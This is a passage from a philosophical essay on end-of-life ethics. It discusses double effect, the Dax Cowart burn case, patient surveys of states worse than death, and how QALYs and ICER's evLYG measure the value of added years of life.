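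The ban on withdrawal may also shorten some lives. A patient who knows that he cannot come off a ventilator once he is on it may refuse a trial of ventilation that would have helped him. Gilbar and Karako-Eyal (2018) interviewed Israeli physicians and found differences between their practice and the legal limits on withdrawing ventilation.

According to *End-of-Life Care in Israel* (2012), the law replaced an approach based on the patient's rights with one based on the physician's duty and the sanctity of life. The law is still not survival-based, because it assumes that reasonable people will give up some length of life to escape pain. If a patient has not defined significant suffering for himself, the law defines it as pain that a reasonable person would make a substantial effort to avoid, even if that significantly reduced his life expectancy.

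### Ordinary and extraordinary means

Catholic theologians have held since the sixteenth century that a sick person must use ordinary means of staying alive but may refuse extraordinary ones. A treatment is ordinary if it offers the particular patient a reasonable hope of benefit without an excessive burden, whether or not it is common or simple. The same operation can therefore be ordinary for one person and extraordinary for another.

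Pope Pius XII applied the distinction to ventilators in a November 1957 address to anaesthetists. He said that people normally have to use only means that impose no grave burden on themselves or others, and that which means these are depends on the person, the place and the time. He accepted that a doctor could stop ventilating a deeply unconscious patient when the treatment placed too great a burden on the family. Israeli law does not allow this. He argued that a stricter duty would make higher goods too hard to reach, because life and health serve spiritual ends, so on his view survival is not the highest good.

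The Vatican's 1980 Declaration on Euthanasia notes that some people prefer to call treatments proportionate or disproportionate. Under the declaration, a patient whose death is imminent may refuse treatment that would bring only a precarious and burdensome prolongation of life, and this refusal is not considered suicide. Hospitals have sometimes overridden refusals even from competent patients. For example, doctors treated Dax Cowart, a burn patient, against his will.

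The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Samaritanus bonus* (2020), a letter on the care of the dying, keeps the same structure. According to *Accompanying life, always* (2024), an account of the letter by the Catholic movement Communion and Liberation, doctors must support basic bodily functions for as long as the body can benefit. Treatment of the disease itself must be medically appropriate and must not feel burdensome to the patient. Unconscious patients have a right to food and water, but *Vatican publishes 'Samaritanus bonus'*, a summary from the Catholic bishops of England and Wales (CBCEW), notes that tube feeding can become disproportionate if it stops working or if the way it is given is too burdensome.

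Pope Leo XIV has kept up the opposition to intentional killing. At Lourdes in September 2026, he told sick pilgrims that medicine "must never become the servant of programmed death", according to Catholic Culture's *Pope Leo laments 'false compassion' of assisted suicide*. CBS News' *Pope Leo criticizes legalization of assisted dying as immoral "false compassion"* (2026) also reports his remarks there.

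### Pain relief that may shorten life

If intentional killing is always wrong, a doctor needs to know whether she may give a dying man enough morphine to stop his pain when the dose might also hasten his death by slowing his breathing. Catholic moralists answer with the principle of double effect. Under this principle, a person may perform an act with one good effect and one bad effect if the act is not wrong in itself, she intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not her means of producing the good one, and she has a serious enough reason to accept the bad one.

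Giving morphine is not wrong in itself. The doctor wants to stop the man's pain, and the drug does this by acting on his nervous system, so he does not have to die for it to work. If she instead injects potassium chloride to stop his heart, the pain ends only because he dies, so her plan fails if he survives.

Pius XII approved pain relief of this kind in 1957, and *Samaritanus bonus* accepts sedation that hastens death but not sedation that "directly and intentionally causes death". Waldenberg reached a similar conclusion about morphine, reasoning that God's permission to heal includes permission to relieve pain. Steinberg adds that the doctor must be trying to relieve pain, not to hasten death. He also reports Auerbach's argument that no single injection shortens life, only the whole series. This defence is weak because a doctor ordering a later injection knows about the earlier ones.

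Israeli law is stricter than double effect in one respect. It requires doctors to do everything possible to relieve pain, even at a reasonable risk of death, but it does not permit an act that will almost certainly cause death, whatever the motive. Double effect can allow an act that the doctor is certain will hasten death, as long as she does not intend the death and her reason is serious enough.

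A common objection is that two doctors might give identical injections, one hoping the patient will die and the other hoping he will not, and it seems odd to call only one of the injections wrong. Part of the answer is that intentions usually affect what people do. A doctor who wants only to relieve pain will stop raising the dose when the patient is comfortable, but one who wants the patient to die will not. If both doctors would do the same thing in every circumstance, their different intentions may matter more for judging the doctors than for judging the injections.

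The condition that there be a serious enough reason matters more for survival-based theories. If nothing could outweigh an hour of life, no amount of pain would be a serious enough reason to risk losing one. Some authorities accept this, and Steinberg cites an article by Rabbi Avigdor Nebenzahl that treats pain relief that shortens life as murder. But anyone who uses double effect to permit the morphine accepts that relieving pain can justify a shorter life.

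### Judging the treatment or judging the life

The legal scholar John Keown divides opinion about such patients into three camps: medical vitalism, the sanctity of life and quality of life. On the quality-of-life view, some lives are not worth living, and it can be right to end them intentionally. Keown defends the sanctity view, which he takes to forbid intentional killing by omission as well as by act. He holds that doctors may ask whether a treatment is worthwhile but never whether a patient's life is.

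Keown developed the division partly in response to the case of Tony Bland, a young football supporter left in a vegetative state by the 1989 Hillsborough stadium crush. In 1993 Britain's highest court allowed Bland's doctors to stop tube-feeding him. Keown argued that the judges had confused the sanctity of life with vitalism, and that when they rejected vitalism they ended up judging the worth of Bland's life instead of the worth of his treatment.

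The Australian philosopher Helga Kuhse had already attacked the distinction between ordinary and extraordinary treatment in *The Sanctity-of-Life Doctrine in Medicine* (1987). Her argument can be illustrated with two patients who need a ventilator. Doctors call it ordinary for a young woman with pneumonia and extraordinary for a man dying of cancer, though the tube is no more uncomfortable for him. The patients differ in the life they can expect afterwards. Kuhse concludes that people who call a treatment too burdensome are really judging that the life it would give is not good enough, and that the sanctity view relies on a judgement it forbids.

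Defenders of Keown's view have a good answer to that pair of patients. The woman may gain fifty years from the ventilator and the man a week, so they can explain the difference by how much life the treatment gives, without judging how good that life would be. Some burdens also come from the treatment itself, such as the nausea in Moen's medicine case. Similarly, a man can refuse an amputation because he dreads the operation, without judging life on one leg to be worthless.

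Rabbi Judah's case is harder for the sanctity view because the treatment did not burden him. The prayers did not hurt him, and the sages did the fasting. All his suffering came from the disease, so the only reason to stop praying was what his remaining time would be like. If the disciples were right to keep praying, the sanctity view gives the same verdict as vitalism here. If they should have stopped, somebody had to judge that more of this life would be bad for him.

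A defender can accept that another week of agony would be bad for a man and still reject the conclusions Kuhse draws from this. It does not follow that he matters less than other people, or that anyone may kill him. The ban on killing can have a different basis, such as God's ownership of life or the danger of giving doctors the power to kill. Being sure that a neighbour would be happier without her money does not give someone the right to take it. This is a reasonable position, but it gives up the claim that doctors judge only treatments.

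Kuhse also objects that a doctor who withholds treatment because the life it would prolong is bad intends the patient to die, which the sanctity view forbids. The man who refuses the amputation does not intend his own death, since he would be delighted to survive without it. The maidservant would surely have welcomed Rabbi Judah's recovery, but she did intend his death, because she asked for it as the way to end his pain and threw the jar to bring it about. Isserles's rule can excuse her because she only removed what was keeping him from dying, but double effect cannot, because his death was her means of ending his pain. A Catholic could still say that the disciples were free to stop praying once their prayers could no longer heal him, and that if she threw the jar at all, she should have done so without hoping that he would die.

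## Dax Cowart, a burn patient treated against his will

Dax Cowart told his doctors for more than a year that he did not want to go on living, but they treated him anyway. He survived and came to enjoy his life, though he maintained until he died that they should have let him refuse treatment.

In July 1973 Cowart was 25, a former Air Force pilot and rodeo rider who planned to go into real estate with his father. As Parsi and Winslade recount in *Why Dax's Case Still Matters* (2019), the two men went to look at land in East Texas, not knowing that leaking propane had filled a creek bed there. Their car stalled, and when they tried to start it, a spark from the carburettor set off an explosion. Cowart's father died on the way to hospital. The fire burned more than two thirds of Cowart's body, blinded him and left him without the use of his hands.

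Doctors in Dallas treated him for eight months. He later compared the tank baths in which staff cleaned his wounds to "being skinned alive". He moved from Dallas to a rehabilitation hospital in Houston, where he soon refused further treatment. The doctor in charge accepted his refusal, but his mother and his attorney took him against his will to a burn unit in Galveston, where the painful procedures began again.

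Cowart described these months in *Confronting Death* (1998), the transcript of a public conversation with Robert Burt, a law professor at Yale. He had fought the staff physically. When he asked to telephone a lawyer, they told him that burn patients could not leave the ward to use a pay phone and that the phone at the nurses' station was for staff. A letter he dictated to a nurse ended up in his doctor's file. After almost a year in hospital, the doctors called in a psychiatrist, Robert White, to have him declared incompetent. White concluded that he was "not in the least incompetent or mentally ill", and a second psychiatrist agreed, but the treatment continued. White also filmed an interview with him, *Please Let Me Die* (1974). Winslade says in *A Tribute for Dax Cowart (1947-2019)* that Cowart argues his case calmly and rationally in the film, though he was heavily medicated.

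For a long time after he left hospital, Cowart could hardly sleep at night or stay awake by day, which made law school impossible, and he tried to kill himself twice. He had already tried once in hospital, by climbing over his bed rails to reach an eighth-floor window. He dated the turning point to 1980, when White helped him sleep better. He finished law school in 1986, practised as a trial lawyer in Texas, and campaigned for patients' rights. He died of cancer in 2019, aged 71.

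In his 1996 conversation with Burt, Cowart said he was happier than most people. When someone in the audience asked whether he was glad that the doctors had fought his request to die, he said he was grateful that they had meant well but not glad that they had forced him, because the pain was "pure hell". Several times a year he asked himself whether, knowing how things had turned out, he would still want the freedom to refuse treatment and die, and he always answered yes.

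### The argument from his recovery

A defender of survival could argue from this case that doctors should perhaps keep patients like Cowart alive until they can see that they were mistaken. Cowart thought that a blind man with ruined hands could not have a life worth living. But he lived for nearly 46 years after the explosion, and he freely admitted that he had been wrong about how good his life could be. If the doctors had obeyed him, he would have lost those years because of a mistake.

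The argument depends on how good Cowart's later life was. If he had stayed as wretched as he was in his first years at home and still lived to 71, a theory that makes survival the highest good would count the forced treatment as just as great a success. Few people would then cite the case in its favour. Anyone who defends the doctors by pointing to his happiness is using a different standard of value.

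Cowart replied that "all's well that ends well" ignores what he had to go through. He told a joke about a Boy Scout who takes an hour to help an old lady across the street because she doesn't want to go. A decision has to be judged by what people could know when they made it, and his doctors could not have known that he would recover so well. If one of his suicide attempts had succeeded, the same decision would have given him a year of agony followed by a few years of despair. Cowart did not think that better knowledge would have justified force either. According to Parsi and Winslade, he said that even knowing he could reach this point, he would not want to be forced through the pain again.

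He may have been wrong about this too. The good years outnumbered the bad ones, and by 1996 he had long argued in public for the right to refuse, which would have made it awkward to change his mind. On the other hand, he said that the mind "mercifully blocks out" much of such pain, so he probably remembered it as less bad than it was, which would tend to make the treatment seem more worthwhile.

He also had two reasons for refusing treatment. He told Burt's audience that the overriding one was the pain, and that the quality of his future life was a distant second. His recovery disproved only the second. He knew that the pain would eventually end, but he was not willing to endure it until then. He could judge that the life ahead was not worth that much pain without being wrong about the future.

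But Cowart may have remembered his reasons as simpler than they were. Burt read out a passage from White's 1974 interview in which Cowart called his blindness "one big factor" and said he did not want to go on "as a blind and a cripple". Cowart also told the 1996 audience that even if his pain had been under control, his physical condition and the future he foresaw would still have counted against treatment, though with better support he might have been persuaded. So even with good pain relief, he might have refused treatment because he wrongly predicted what his life would be like, and missed a life he would have come to love. This version of the case helps the defender most.

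Other burn patients have disagreed with him. Parsi and Winslade cite a 2006 study in which Luke Brewster and colleagues interviewed six people with burns at a medical centre near Chicago. All six thought it unrealistic to expect informed consent at the time of the injury, and none thought that withdrawing treatment would have been right for them. The sample is very small and can't include patients who refused treatment and died. Still, it suggests that Cowart didn't speak for everyone with severe burns, which he never claimed to do. The study doesn't justify the attitude of a burn doctor, also quoted by Parsi and Winslade, who said of his patients, "They all want to die, and I just ignore them."

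The argument from recovery also does not apply to people who will not recover. A hospice nurse in Burt's audience described a dying man who had a recliner, a television remote and morphine, and who told her that this wasn't a life. He stopped all his medication except the morphine, and he died. She said he had been ready for his death, though she had not. Nobody could have told him that he would be glad in seven years, and Burt, who thought doctors should argue with patients, agreed that stopping him would have been wrong.

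### Burt's "end of the day"

Burt accepted that the choice finally belonged to the patient, but he disagreed with Cowart about what should happen first. He thought a doctor who hears "I don't want treatment" must ask why, and may argue strenuously with the answer. Cowart had been proud of his strength, and he entered the hospital with the ideas about disability of someone who had never been disabled. He once told his mother that all he would be able to do was sit on a street corner and sell pencils. Burt thought somebody should have challenged this belief by bringing people to talk to Cowart, and that no one could do it in ten minutes.

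Cowart partly agreed. He said that if he were called to the bedside of a patient like himself, he would ask about the patient's concerns, try to get the pain treated and even confront the patient. He would also be honest that it had taken him seven years to feel that life was really worth living. If the patient still refused treatment, he would accept that.

Cowart thought that a patient in as much pain as he had been in should not have to wait longer than a day for doctors to honor a refusal of treatment. "For me, one hour was an eternity," he said. Without pain, or something equally urgent, he would have accepted weeks or perhaps months, but not years. He feared that doctors would treat any maximum wait as a minimum. Burt replied that he wanted time to try to control the pain, and that if he failed, the patient could say that it was enough.

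One episode in the hospital supports Burt's faith in conversation, but not the use of force. Cowart had refused an operation on his hands because earlier surgery had hurt so much. A medical student who visited him every day asked whether he would agree if he could be kept out of pain. The director of the burn ward then promised to give him as much pain relief as was safe. Cowart consented, and the director kept his word.

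This suggests why no single waiting period can suit everyone. A month's delay does little harm to a patient who is comfortable but frightened of the future, and it may save him from a serious mistake. But if a patient's wounds have to be scrubbed every day, a month of that treatment is a large part of what he is trying to refuse.

### Conditions that patients rate as worse than death

Cowart was predicting what blindness would be like when he had barely begun to live with it. Many people make such predictions about illness and disability. Between July 2015 and March 2016, Rubin, Buehler and Halpern asked 180 seriously ill patients in a Philadelphia hospital to compare various conditions with death. Patients could rate each condition as worse than death, neither better nor worse, a little better, somewhat better, or much better, as Rubin explains in *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would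 Be Worse Than Death?*, a post for CHIBE, a University of Pennsylvania research centre.

Most of the seriously ill patients surveyed thought that some conditions were no better than death. According to HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients*, 124 patients (69 per cent) gave one of the two lowest ratings to incontinence of bowel and bladder, 121 (67 per cent) to needing a breathing tube to live, and 97 (54 per cent) to needing care around the clock. More than 70 per cent thought life in a wheelchair was somewhat or much better than death.

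If these ratings are right, any theory on which being alive is always better than being dead is wrong about many lives. But Rubin doubts that most of these patients would rather die than live with incontinence. The survey named one problem at a time, and people who focus on one feature of a situation tend to exaggerate its importance. Some patients may have imagined a general decline that included incontinence. Most did not have the condition they were rating, and people are poor at predicting how they will feel. The published percentages also combine patients who thought a condition was worse than death with those who thought it was neither better nor worse.

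Such ratings change over time. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time*, a summary from a US government agency, describes a study in which older people rated seven conditions twice. For four of the most severe, including coma and constant uncontrolled pain, between a quarter and a third of those who had first rated the condition worse than death later rated it better. Answers were less stable when the interviews were further apart.

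Judgments about which states are worse than death also change with the circumstances people imagine. *Does context matter?*, a survey experiment in three countries, estimated the share of possible health states that people would consider worse than being dead. In Britain the share was 12.2 per cent when the questions gave no context and 24.6 per cent when respondents imagined having three months to live with limited support. It rose from 5.3 to 14.7 per cent in Ireland and from 15.5 to 32.5 per cent in Australia. Part of what people dread may therefore be being ill without help, which other people could provide.

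*Patient perspectives on states worse than death* (2021) reports interviews with 29 seriously ill people aged 65 or over who had recently gone home from hospital. When describing states worse than death, they most often mentioned being a burden on the people they loved and losing the ability to connect with others. They also worried that their opinions would change as their health did.

*Hierarchy of preferred patient outcomes* (2025), a survey of people who had gone home after acute respiratory failure, gives some support to survival-based ethics. At each of three points in time, they ranked survival above eight other outcomes, with thinking and physical function next. But the survey covered only people who had survived well enough to go home. A person could also rank survival first because the other eight outcomes require it, and still think it isn't worth having in every condition.

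### Happiness in locked-in syndrome

People who have a condition have the best evidence about it. Locked-in syndrome, which usually follows a stroke in the brainstem, leaves people fully conscious but unable to speak or move their limbs. In the classic form, they communicate by blinking or moving their eyes. In *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) sent a questionnaire to 168 members of a French association for people with the syndrome. Ninety-one replied, and 65 answered fully enough to include. The respondents had lived with the syndrome for a median of eight years, and some had recovered a little speech or movement.

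Each person rated their well-being from −5, the worst period of their life, to +5, the best period before the stroke. Forty-seven people, or 72 per cent, gave a rating of zero or above, which the researchers counted as happy, and their median rating was +3. The other 18 had a median of −4. Four of the 59 people who answered a question about euthanasia wanted it.

These figures probably make life with the syndrome look better than it is. The people who did not reply may have been the least happy, and those who skipped the questions about well-being were in more pain than the rest. Respondents all needed a helper to answer, and may have been reluctant to say in front of the helper that they were miserable. The figures also exclude people who could not communicate at all. Still, even if everyone else invited was miserable, the 47 happy people would be 28 per cent of the total, and most healthy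 people would surely have guessed a lower number.

Patients who had been locked in longer tended to be happier. People may adapt, but unhappy patients may also have died sooner and so left the sample. Bruno and colleagues recommend that patients who ask to die soon after the stroke wait until their well-being has settled, which may take up to a year. They do not think the happiness of the majority invalidates the other patients' requests.

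They found that only about half of the people who called themselves happy wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped, which is awkward for survival-based theories. Perhaps some of them were less happy than they said. But a person can also enjoy her life without wanting doctors to do everything possible to extend it.

A survey in Sweden found a similar gap between what healthy people imagine and what patients report. In *People in states worse than dead*, Bernfort, Gerdle and colleagues (2018) identified 115 people aged 65 or over whose health counted as worse than being dead on a scale based on the British public's judgements. About 45 per cent of them said they were happy or fairly happy.

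One objection is that these patients have merely lowered their standards, and that a person can get used to a bad life without its becoming good. In *Adaptation and illness severity* (2023), the philosopher Borgar Jølstad allows that some kinds of adaptation, such as denial, may be bad for a person overall. But he argues that adapting is always good in one way, because it reduces suffering. He asks readers to compare two equally poor people, one happy and one miserable, and says most would rather be the happy one.

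His main point is that people cannot adapt to everything. Chronic pain has a large and lasting effect on well-being, and patients with depression rate their own state lower than the general public does. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman's explanation is that people normally stop attending to a situation that stays the same, but pain and depression keep drawing their attention. So healthy people may overestimate how bad it would be to be paralysed and underestimate how bad it would be to live with constant pain.

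This gives reasons to trust some intuitions about unbearable lives more than others. A person in agony who says that he can't stand it is reporting something he knows better than anyone else does, and Cowart's judgement about his pain was of this kind. His judgement about blindness was a prediction, and the evidence suggests that people who predict they could never be happy if they were blind are often too gloomy. A patient who makes such a prediction should hear that evidence, and it would help him to meet people who have lived with the same disability for years. If he still thinks his life is unbearable after a year or two, he is no longer predicting, and the happiness of other patients is a poor reason to doubt him.

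### Consent and the right to be wrong

The philosopher Julian Savulescu, responding to the French survey in the Uehiro Centre's *Ethical Lessons From Locked-In Syndrome*, argues that doctors should let a competent patient die if he understands all this and still does not want to wait. People may refuse treatment even when their lives are going well, as Jehovah's Witnesses do when they refuse blood transfusions. Their right to refuse therefore can't depend on whether their lives are worth living or whether they have predicted their future correctly.

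Cowart agreed, saying that true freedom sometimes includes the right to make the wrong choice. He compared forced treatment to amputating a person's arm without consent, which almost everybody would condemn even if the person turned out to be better off.

A defender of survival can accept this argument and keep part of the theory by saying that survival was the best thing for Cowart but that the doctors had no right to impose it. People can likewise think a friend's marriage is a disaster without thinking they have the right to break it up. The appeal to consent therefore defeats medical vitalism but doesn't settle what is good for the patient. To show that survival was not the highest good for Cowart, a critic has to argue that the pain gave him a good reason to refuse treatment.

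### Velleman on the value of a person

The American philosopher David Velleman denies that weighing the pain against the later happiness can settle whether a person may end her life. In *Beyond Price* (Velleman, 2015), he defines a person's good as what it makes sense to want for her out of love for her, which implies that benefits and burdens matter because she matters. He adds Kant's idea that a person's rational nature, her capacity to think and to act for reasons, gives her a value that nobody may weigh against self-interest, including her own.

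If that is right, people who end their lives because the burdens outweigh the benefits are reasoning confusedly. They give up the person to gain something that was worth wanting only for that person's sake.

Velleman's view is not survival-based, since he values the person rather than the state of being alive. He thinks people sometimes have an obligation to help someone die, when circumstances are destroying that person's dignity beyond repair. But he also thinks such circumstances usually damage the person's ability to decide. If a patient can still make a fully rational choice to die, he thinks that ability is itself a reason not to make it, at least not yet. White found Cowart competent, which seems to show that the doctors should have obeyed him. On Velleman's view, that competence would be a reason for Cowart not to have asked for death.

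Cowart's case is difficult for Velleman because Cowart was in extreme pain and could still reason about it. If only the destruction of a person's rational capacities can justify choosing death, a patient who can still reason in agony has less justification than one who cannot, which seems to penalise him for his self-control. Velleman could answer that Cowart reasoned well in an interview but might not have been able to reason at all in the tank. That may be true, but then the patient's reason for wanting to die is strongest when he is least able to state it, and he can act on it only between treatments.

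A reply based on suffering goes further and rejects the comparison with the painting, because a painting can't suffer as it fades. Agony is bad for whoever feels it, including a dog, which has no rational nature in Kant's sense. People who love a dog may have it put down to end its pain, and they aren't exchanging it for something less valuable. Velleman would say that a person has a kind of value that a dog lacks, but it would be strange if that extra value made it harder to show a person mercy. He says that love should guide the choice of death, and someone who loves a person can want their suffering to end even when only death will end it. Rabbi Judah's maidservant prayed for his death while his mind, as far as we know from the story, was clear.

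The reply based on consent does not refute Velleman's argument, but it limits what follows from it. Even if Cowart was wrong to want to die, his doctors were not entitled to scrub his burns while he fought them. Kantian respect for a person's capacity to choose seems to forbid that too. Velleman offers his argument as a way of thinking about such decisions and does not propose any policy or law.

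He separately argues that euthanasia should not be an option for every patient, because having an option can harm a person even if she uses it wisely. A night cashier, for example, is better off if he cannot open the safe, because robbers then have no reason to threaten him. A patient who may ask to die can come under pressure to do so, including from her own fear that other people are tired of her. The interviews with older patients make this worry more plausible, since being a burden on loved ones was among the most common reasons they gave for thinking a condition worse than death.

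The argument has much less force against a right to refuse treatment. Cowart was already bearing the burden he wanted to escape, and taking the choice away did not spare him any pressure. Savulescu also treats the two rights differently. In a comment under his article, he writes that doctors must respect a competent refusal, but that a person's desire for help in dying is not in itself a reason to give it. The helper has to judge whether there is a good reason for the death, and Savulescu would consider both whether the person is unhappy and what her life still contains, such as close relationships and worthwhile things to do.

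## Health policy that counts every added year equally

Cowart's doctors were deciding about one man, but insurers and health services decide which treatments to pay for on behalf of thousands of patients, so they need to measure how much good a treatment does. One measure counts every year a treatment adds to a patient's life equally, whatever condition the patient is in.

The simplest measure, life-years gained, is the time patients live with the treatment minus the time they would live without it. Anyone who treats survival as a quantity to maximise would use it. A cure for migraine has little or no value by this measure, because migraine rarely shortens life.

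The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, multiplies time by a health score, where 1 is full health and 0 is being dead. Ten years at 0.7 make seven QALYs. The score usually comes from the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges value for money by the cost of each extra QALY, as NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) explains.

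The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), an American non-profit organisation that assesses drug prices, introduced the equal value of life years gained (evLYG) in December 2018. Campbell, Whittington and Pearson (2023), in *An Alternative Measure of Health for Value Assessment*, set out the calculation while working at ICER. It separates the time a patient would have lived anyway from the time the treatment adds:

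QALYs gained = (time she would have lived anyway × change in her score) + (added time × her score during it)

evLYG = (time she would have lived anyway × change in her score) + (added time × 0.851)

The weight of 0.851 is the average score in a sample of American adults. An earlier measure by the Norwegian economist Erik Nord and his colleagues gave added time a weight of 1, as if everyone spent it in perfect health. ICER's current rules for economic analyses, updated in October 2025 (ICER 2025), refer analysts to Campbell and his co-authors for the evLYG. The rules also use 0.851 at every age to estimate how much health people lose to a disease.

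### A gain of 1.7 from two years worse than death

Suppose a patient will live for one year without treatment, at a score of 0.5. With treatment she will live for three years, the first at 0.5 and the other two at −0.2. A score below zero means a condition worse than being dead, and suppose she agrees that those two years would be worse than being dead.

| Measure | First year | Two added years | Total |
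|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained | 0 | 2 × 1 | 2 |
| QALYs gained | 1 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 | 2 × (−0.2) | −0.4 |
| evLYG | 1 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 | 2 × 0.851 | 1.702 |

The evLYG counts two years that she would rather not live as a gain of 1.702. ICER reduces future benefits by 3 per cent for each year of delay, which would lower this to about 1.63. The total would be the same whether her score in those years was −0.9 or 0.9. ICER's *Value Assessment Framework* (2023) states that the measure credits added years equally, "irrespective of the health state" of the patient.

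The difference could affect what a drug company can charge. ICER calculates the prices at which a treatment would cost $100,000 and $150,000 per unit of health gained. If this treatment brought no other costs, and ignoring the reduction for delay, the higher rate would justify a price of $255,300 using the evLYG, but using QALYs the treatment would not be worth having even if it were free.

Moen's two cases show that the evLYG is only partly survival-based. It favours the cross for his condemned prisoner because it counts the two extra days at full weight and ignores the pain. But in his medicine case, the nausea also affects two years that the patient would have lived anyway. If it lowers her quality-of-life score from 0.9 to 0.6, she loses 0.6 over those years and gains about 0.21 from three extra months, so the evLYG supports Moen's view that she should refuse.

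Treating the two kinds of time differently can also lead to a contradiction. Suppose the first patient's treatment is already standard care, and someone proposes stopping it. Stopping adds no time to her life, so the evLYG equals the change in QALYs, which rise from 0.1 to 0.5. The evLYG therefore counts starting the treatment as a gain of 1.702 and stopping it as a gain of 0.4.

Campbell and his co-authors discuss a similar reversal. They recommend reporting QALYs alongside the evLYG and being cautious when the two point in opposite directions. The two never did so in the 32 comparisons they examined from ICER's reports between 2019 and 2021, and the evLYG was on average 16 per cent higher than the QALY gain. The patient in the example is therefore unusual, but a claim that every added year is a gain has to hold for her too.

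### How a health score falls below zero

The scores come from members of the public. For the newest British set, described in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026), researchers interviewed 1,200 adults about 102 of the 3,125 conditions that the questionnaire can describe. They then used a statistical model to estimate scores for the rest.

The interviewers used a method called time trade-off. In this method, the interviewer asks someone to compare living for ten years in a certain condition and then dying with living a shorter life in full health, and changes the length of the healthy life until the person finds the two equally good. *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers*, a study of a disease that makes the skin blister, describes dividing the healthy years by ten to get the condition's score. Someone who thinks seven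 healthy years are as good as ten years in the condition gives it a score of 0.7.

This question does not work for a person who would rather die at once than live in the condition, since no healthy life is short enough to match it. The interviewer then adds ten healthy years before the ten bad ones. If the person thinks all twenty years are only as good as eight healthy years, she would give up two healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones, and the score is (8 − 10) / 10 = −0.2. The lowest possible score is −1, from someone who would give up all ten healthy years.

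In the new British set, the worst condition scores −0.567. In *EQ-5D population norms for England*, Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026) applied the set to 7,169 adults' answers to a 2017 health survey and found that 1.2 per cent scored below zero. The true share is probably higher, because the survey covered only private households and missed people in care homes.

Cheng and her co-authors also scored the same answers with a set for England published in 2018, and only 0.7 per cent fell below zero, which cut the number of lives rated worse than death by about two fifths. NICE had declined to use that earlier set because of doubts about its data and modelling, so the new figure is probably the better one. Even so, whether a life is rated worse than death depends a good deal on the researchers' methods.

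Critics of the method point out that positive and negative scores come from different questions, so a step from 0.1 to 0 may not mean the same as a step from 0 to −0.1. Cheng and her co-authors also report doubts about whether people's answers about their own imagined lives can support comparisons between people. Schneider's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Towards a Pluralistic Conception of Value in Health*, questions both treating being dead as the zero point and averaging different people's preferences into a single score.

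Most respondents are also imagining conditions they have never had, and the Swedish survey showed that their ratings can be far from what patients say about themselves. A negative score is therefore weak evidence that a particular patient would be better off dead. The example avoids this problem by supposing that the patient shares the public's judgement, but an insurer looking at an average score usually can't tell whether a patient does.

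### The disability objection to QALYs

ICER devised the evLYG in response to critics who said that QALYs discriminate against disabled, elderly and terminally ill people. Suppose a treatment would give ten more years to each of two patients with the same infection. One is disabled and has a quality-of-life score of 0.5, and the other has a score of 0.9. Treating the first gains five QALYs and treating the second gains nine, so a health service that could afford to treat only one would choose the second. The evLYG counts each added year as 0.851, which gives 8.51 for both patients.

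In *Demystifying ICER's Equal Value of Life Years Gained Metric*, O'Day and Mezzio quote the National Council on Disability, a US federal agency, which rejects the assumption that life with a disability is "inherently worse". Many disabled people report being happy, which supports the Council's view. But the objection doesn't depend on the scores being wrong. Even if the first patient's life really is harder, it seems unfair for her disability to also weaken her claim to be saved.

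Simply giving disabled lives higher scores would not solve the problem, because it would reduce the measured benefit of curing a disability or making it easier to live with. Britain's new scores, for example, are higher on average than the old ones, and *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the Office of Health Economics, concludes that they will tend to favour treatments that extend life over those that improve its quality. NICE reports that in a sample of its past decisions, the cost per QALY fell by a median of 12 per cent for cancer medicines and rose by 59 per cent for medicines for other conditions that do not affect how long patients live. NICE accepts that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could lose out.

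The evLYG avoids this problem by using the patient's real score for the years she would have lived anyway and 0.851 for the years that treatment adds. A year at 0.5 therefore counts as 0.5 when a treatment could improve it and as 0.851 when a treatment adds it. Giving the same year two values makes little sense as an estimate of how good the year is for her, but it makes more sense as a rule of fairness, on which people have an equal claim to be kept alive however healthy they are.

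But a rule of fairness need not apply to the patient who gets two years at a quality-of-life weight of −0.2. She has a claim to be kept alive only if she wants to be, and she doesn't want those years. ICER could keep the equal weight for added years that patients want and drop it for years they would rather not live.

A policy that counts added years equally should not use the public's scores to decide which years are worse than death. A year scored 0.01 would then count as 0.851 and a year scored −0.01 as a loss, and a change of value set could move someone from one side to the other. The patient's own judgement would be a better test, though it is harder to collect. ICER already goes a small way in this direction by continuing to report QALYs, partly because they may sometimes better reflect how severely ill patients weigh quality against length of life.

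### Limits in American law

Congress has limited the use of QALYs in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and some disabled Americans. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 barred Medicare from using cost per QALY, or a similar measure that discounts a life because of disability, as a threshold for deciding what to cover or how much to pay.

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare negotiate the prices of some drugs. In these negotiations, Medicare may not use research comparing treatments in a way that values extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person less than extending the life of someone who is younger, not disabled or not terminally ill. *Beyond QALYs* (2026), a conference paper on ICER's reports, describes this as a ban on considering QALYs in the negotiations.

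Taken literally, the rule has the same unwelcome implication as the evLYG. Extending a healthy young person's life counts as a gain, so if extending a dying person's life can never count for less, it must also count as a gain, even when she would rather not have the extra time. Congress was presumably trying to stop Medicare from undervaluing people who want to live, and the rule governs only how officials use certain evidence when setting prices, so it does not require anyone to accept treatment.

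The evLYG appears to satisfy the 2022 Act because it gives all added years the same weight. But the Partnership to Improve Patient Care, an advocacy group that opposes QALYs, notes a drawback for disabled patients in *Equal Value of Life Years Gained (evLYG)*: the measure ignores improvements in quality of life during added years. A drug that gives a disabled patient two comfortable extra years therefore gets no more credit than one that gives her two miserable ones.

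Most of the recent disputes concern QALYs outside the negotiations. In September 2025, PIPC reported that two members of the House of Representatives, Kat Cammack and Kevin Hern, had introduced a bill to ban QALYs. The agency that runs Medicare has since proposed two payment models, GLOBE and GUARD, which would link what Medicare pays for some drugs to prices in other countries. PIPC objected in March 2026 that nearly all the countries involved refer to QALYs, so QALYs could indirectly influence American prices. ICER still takes part in the negotiations, and in 2026 it sent Medicare a report on a drug for Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis.

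### Whether the right to refuse removes the counterexample

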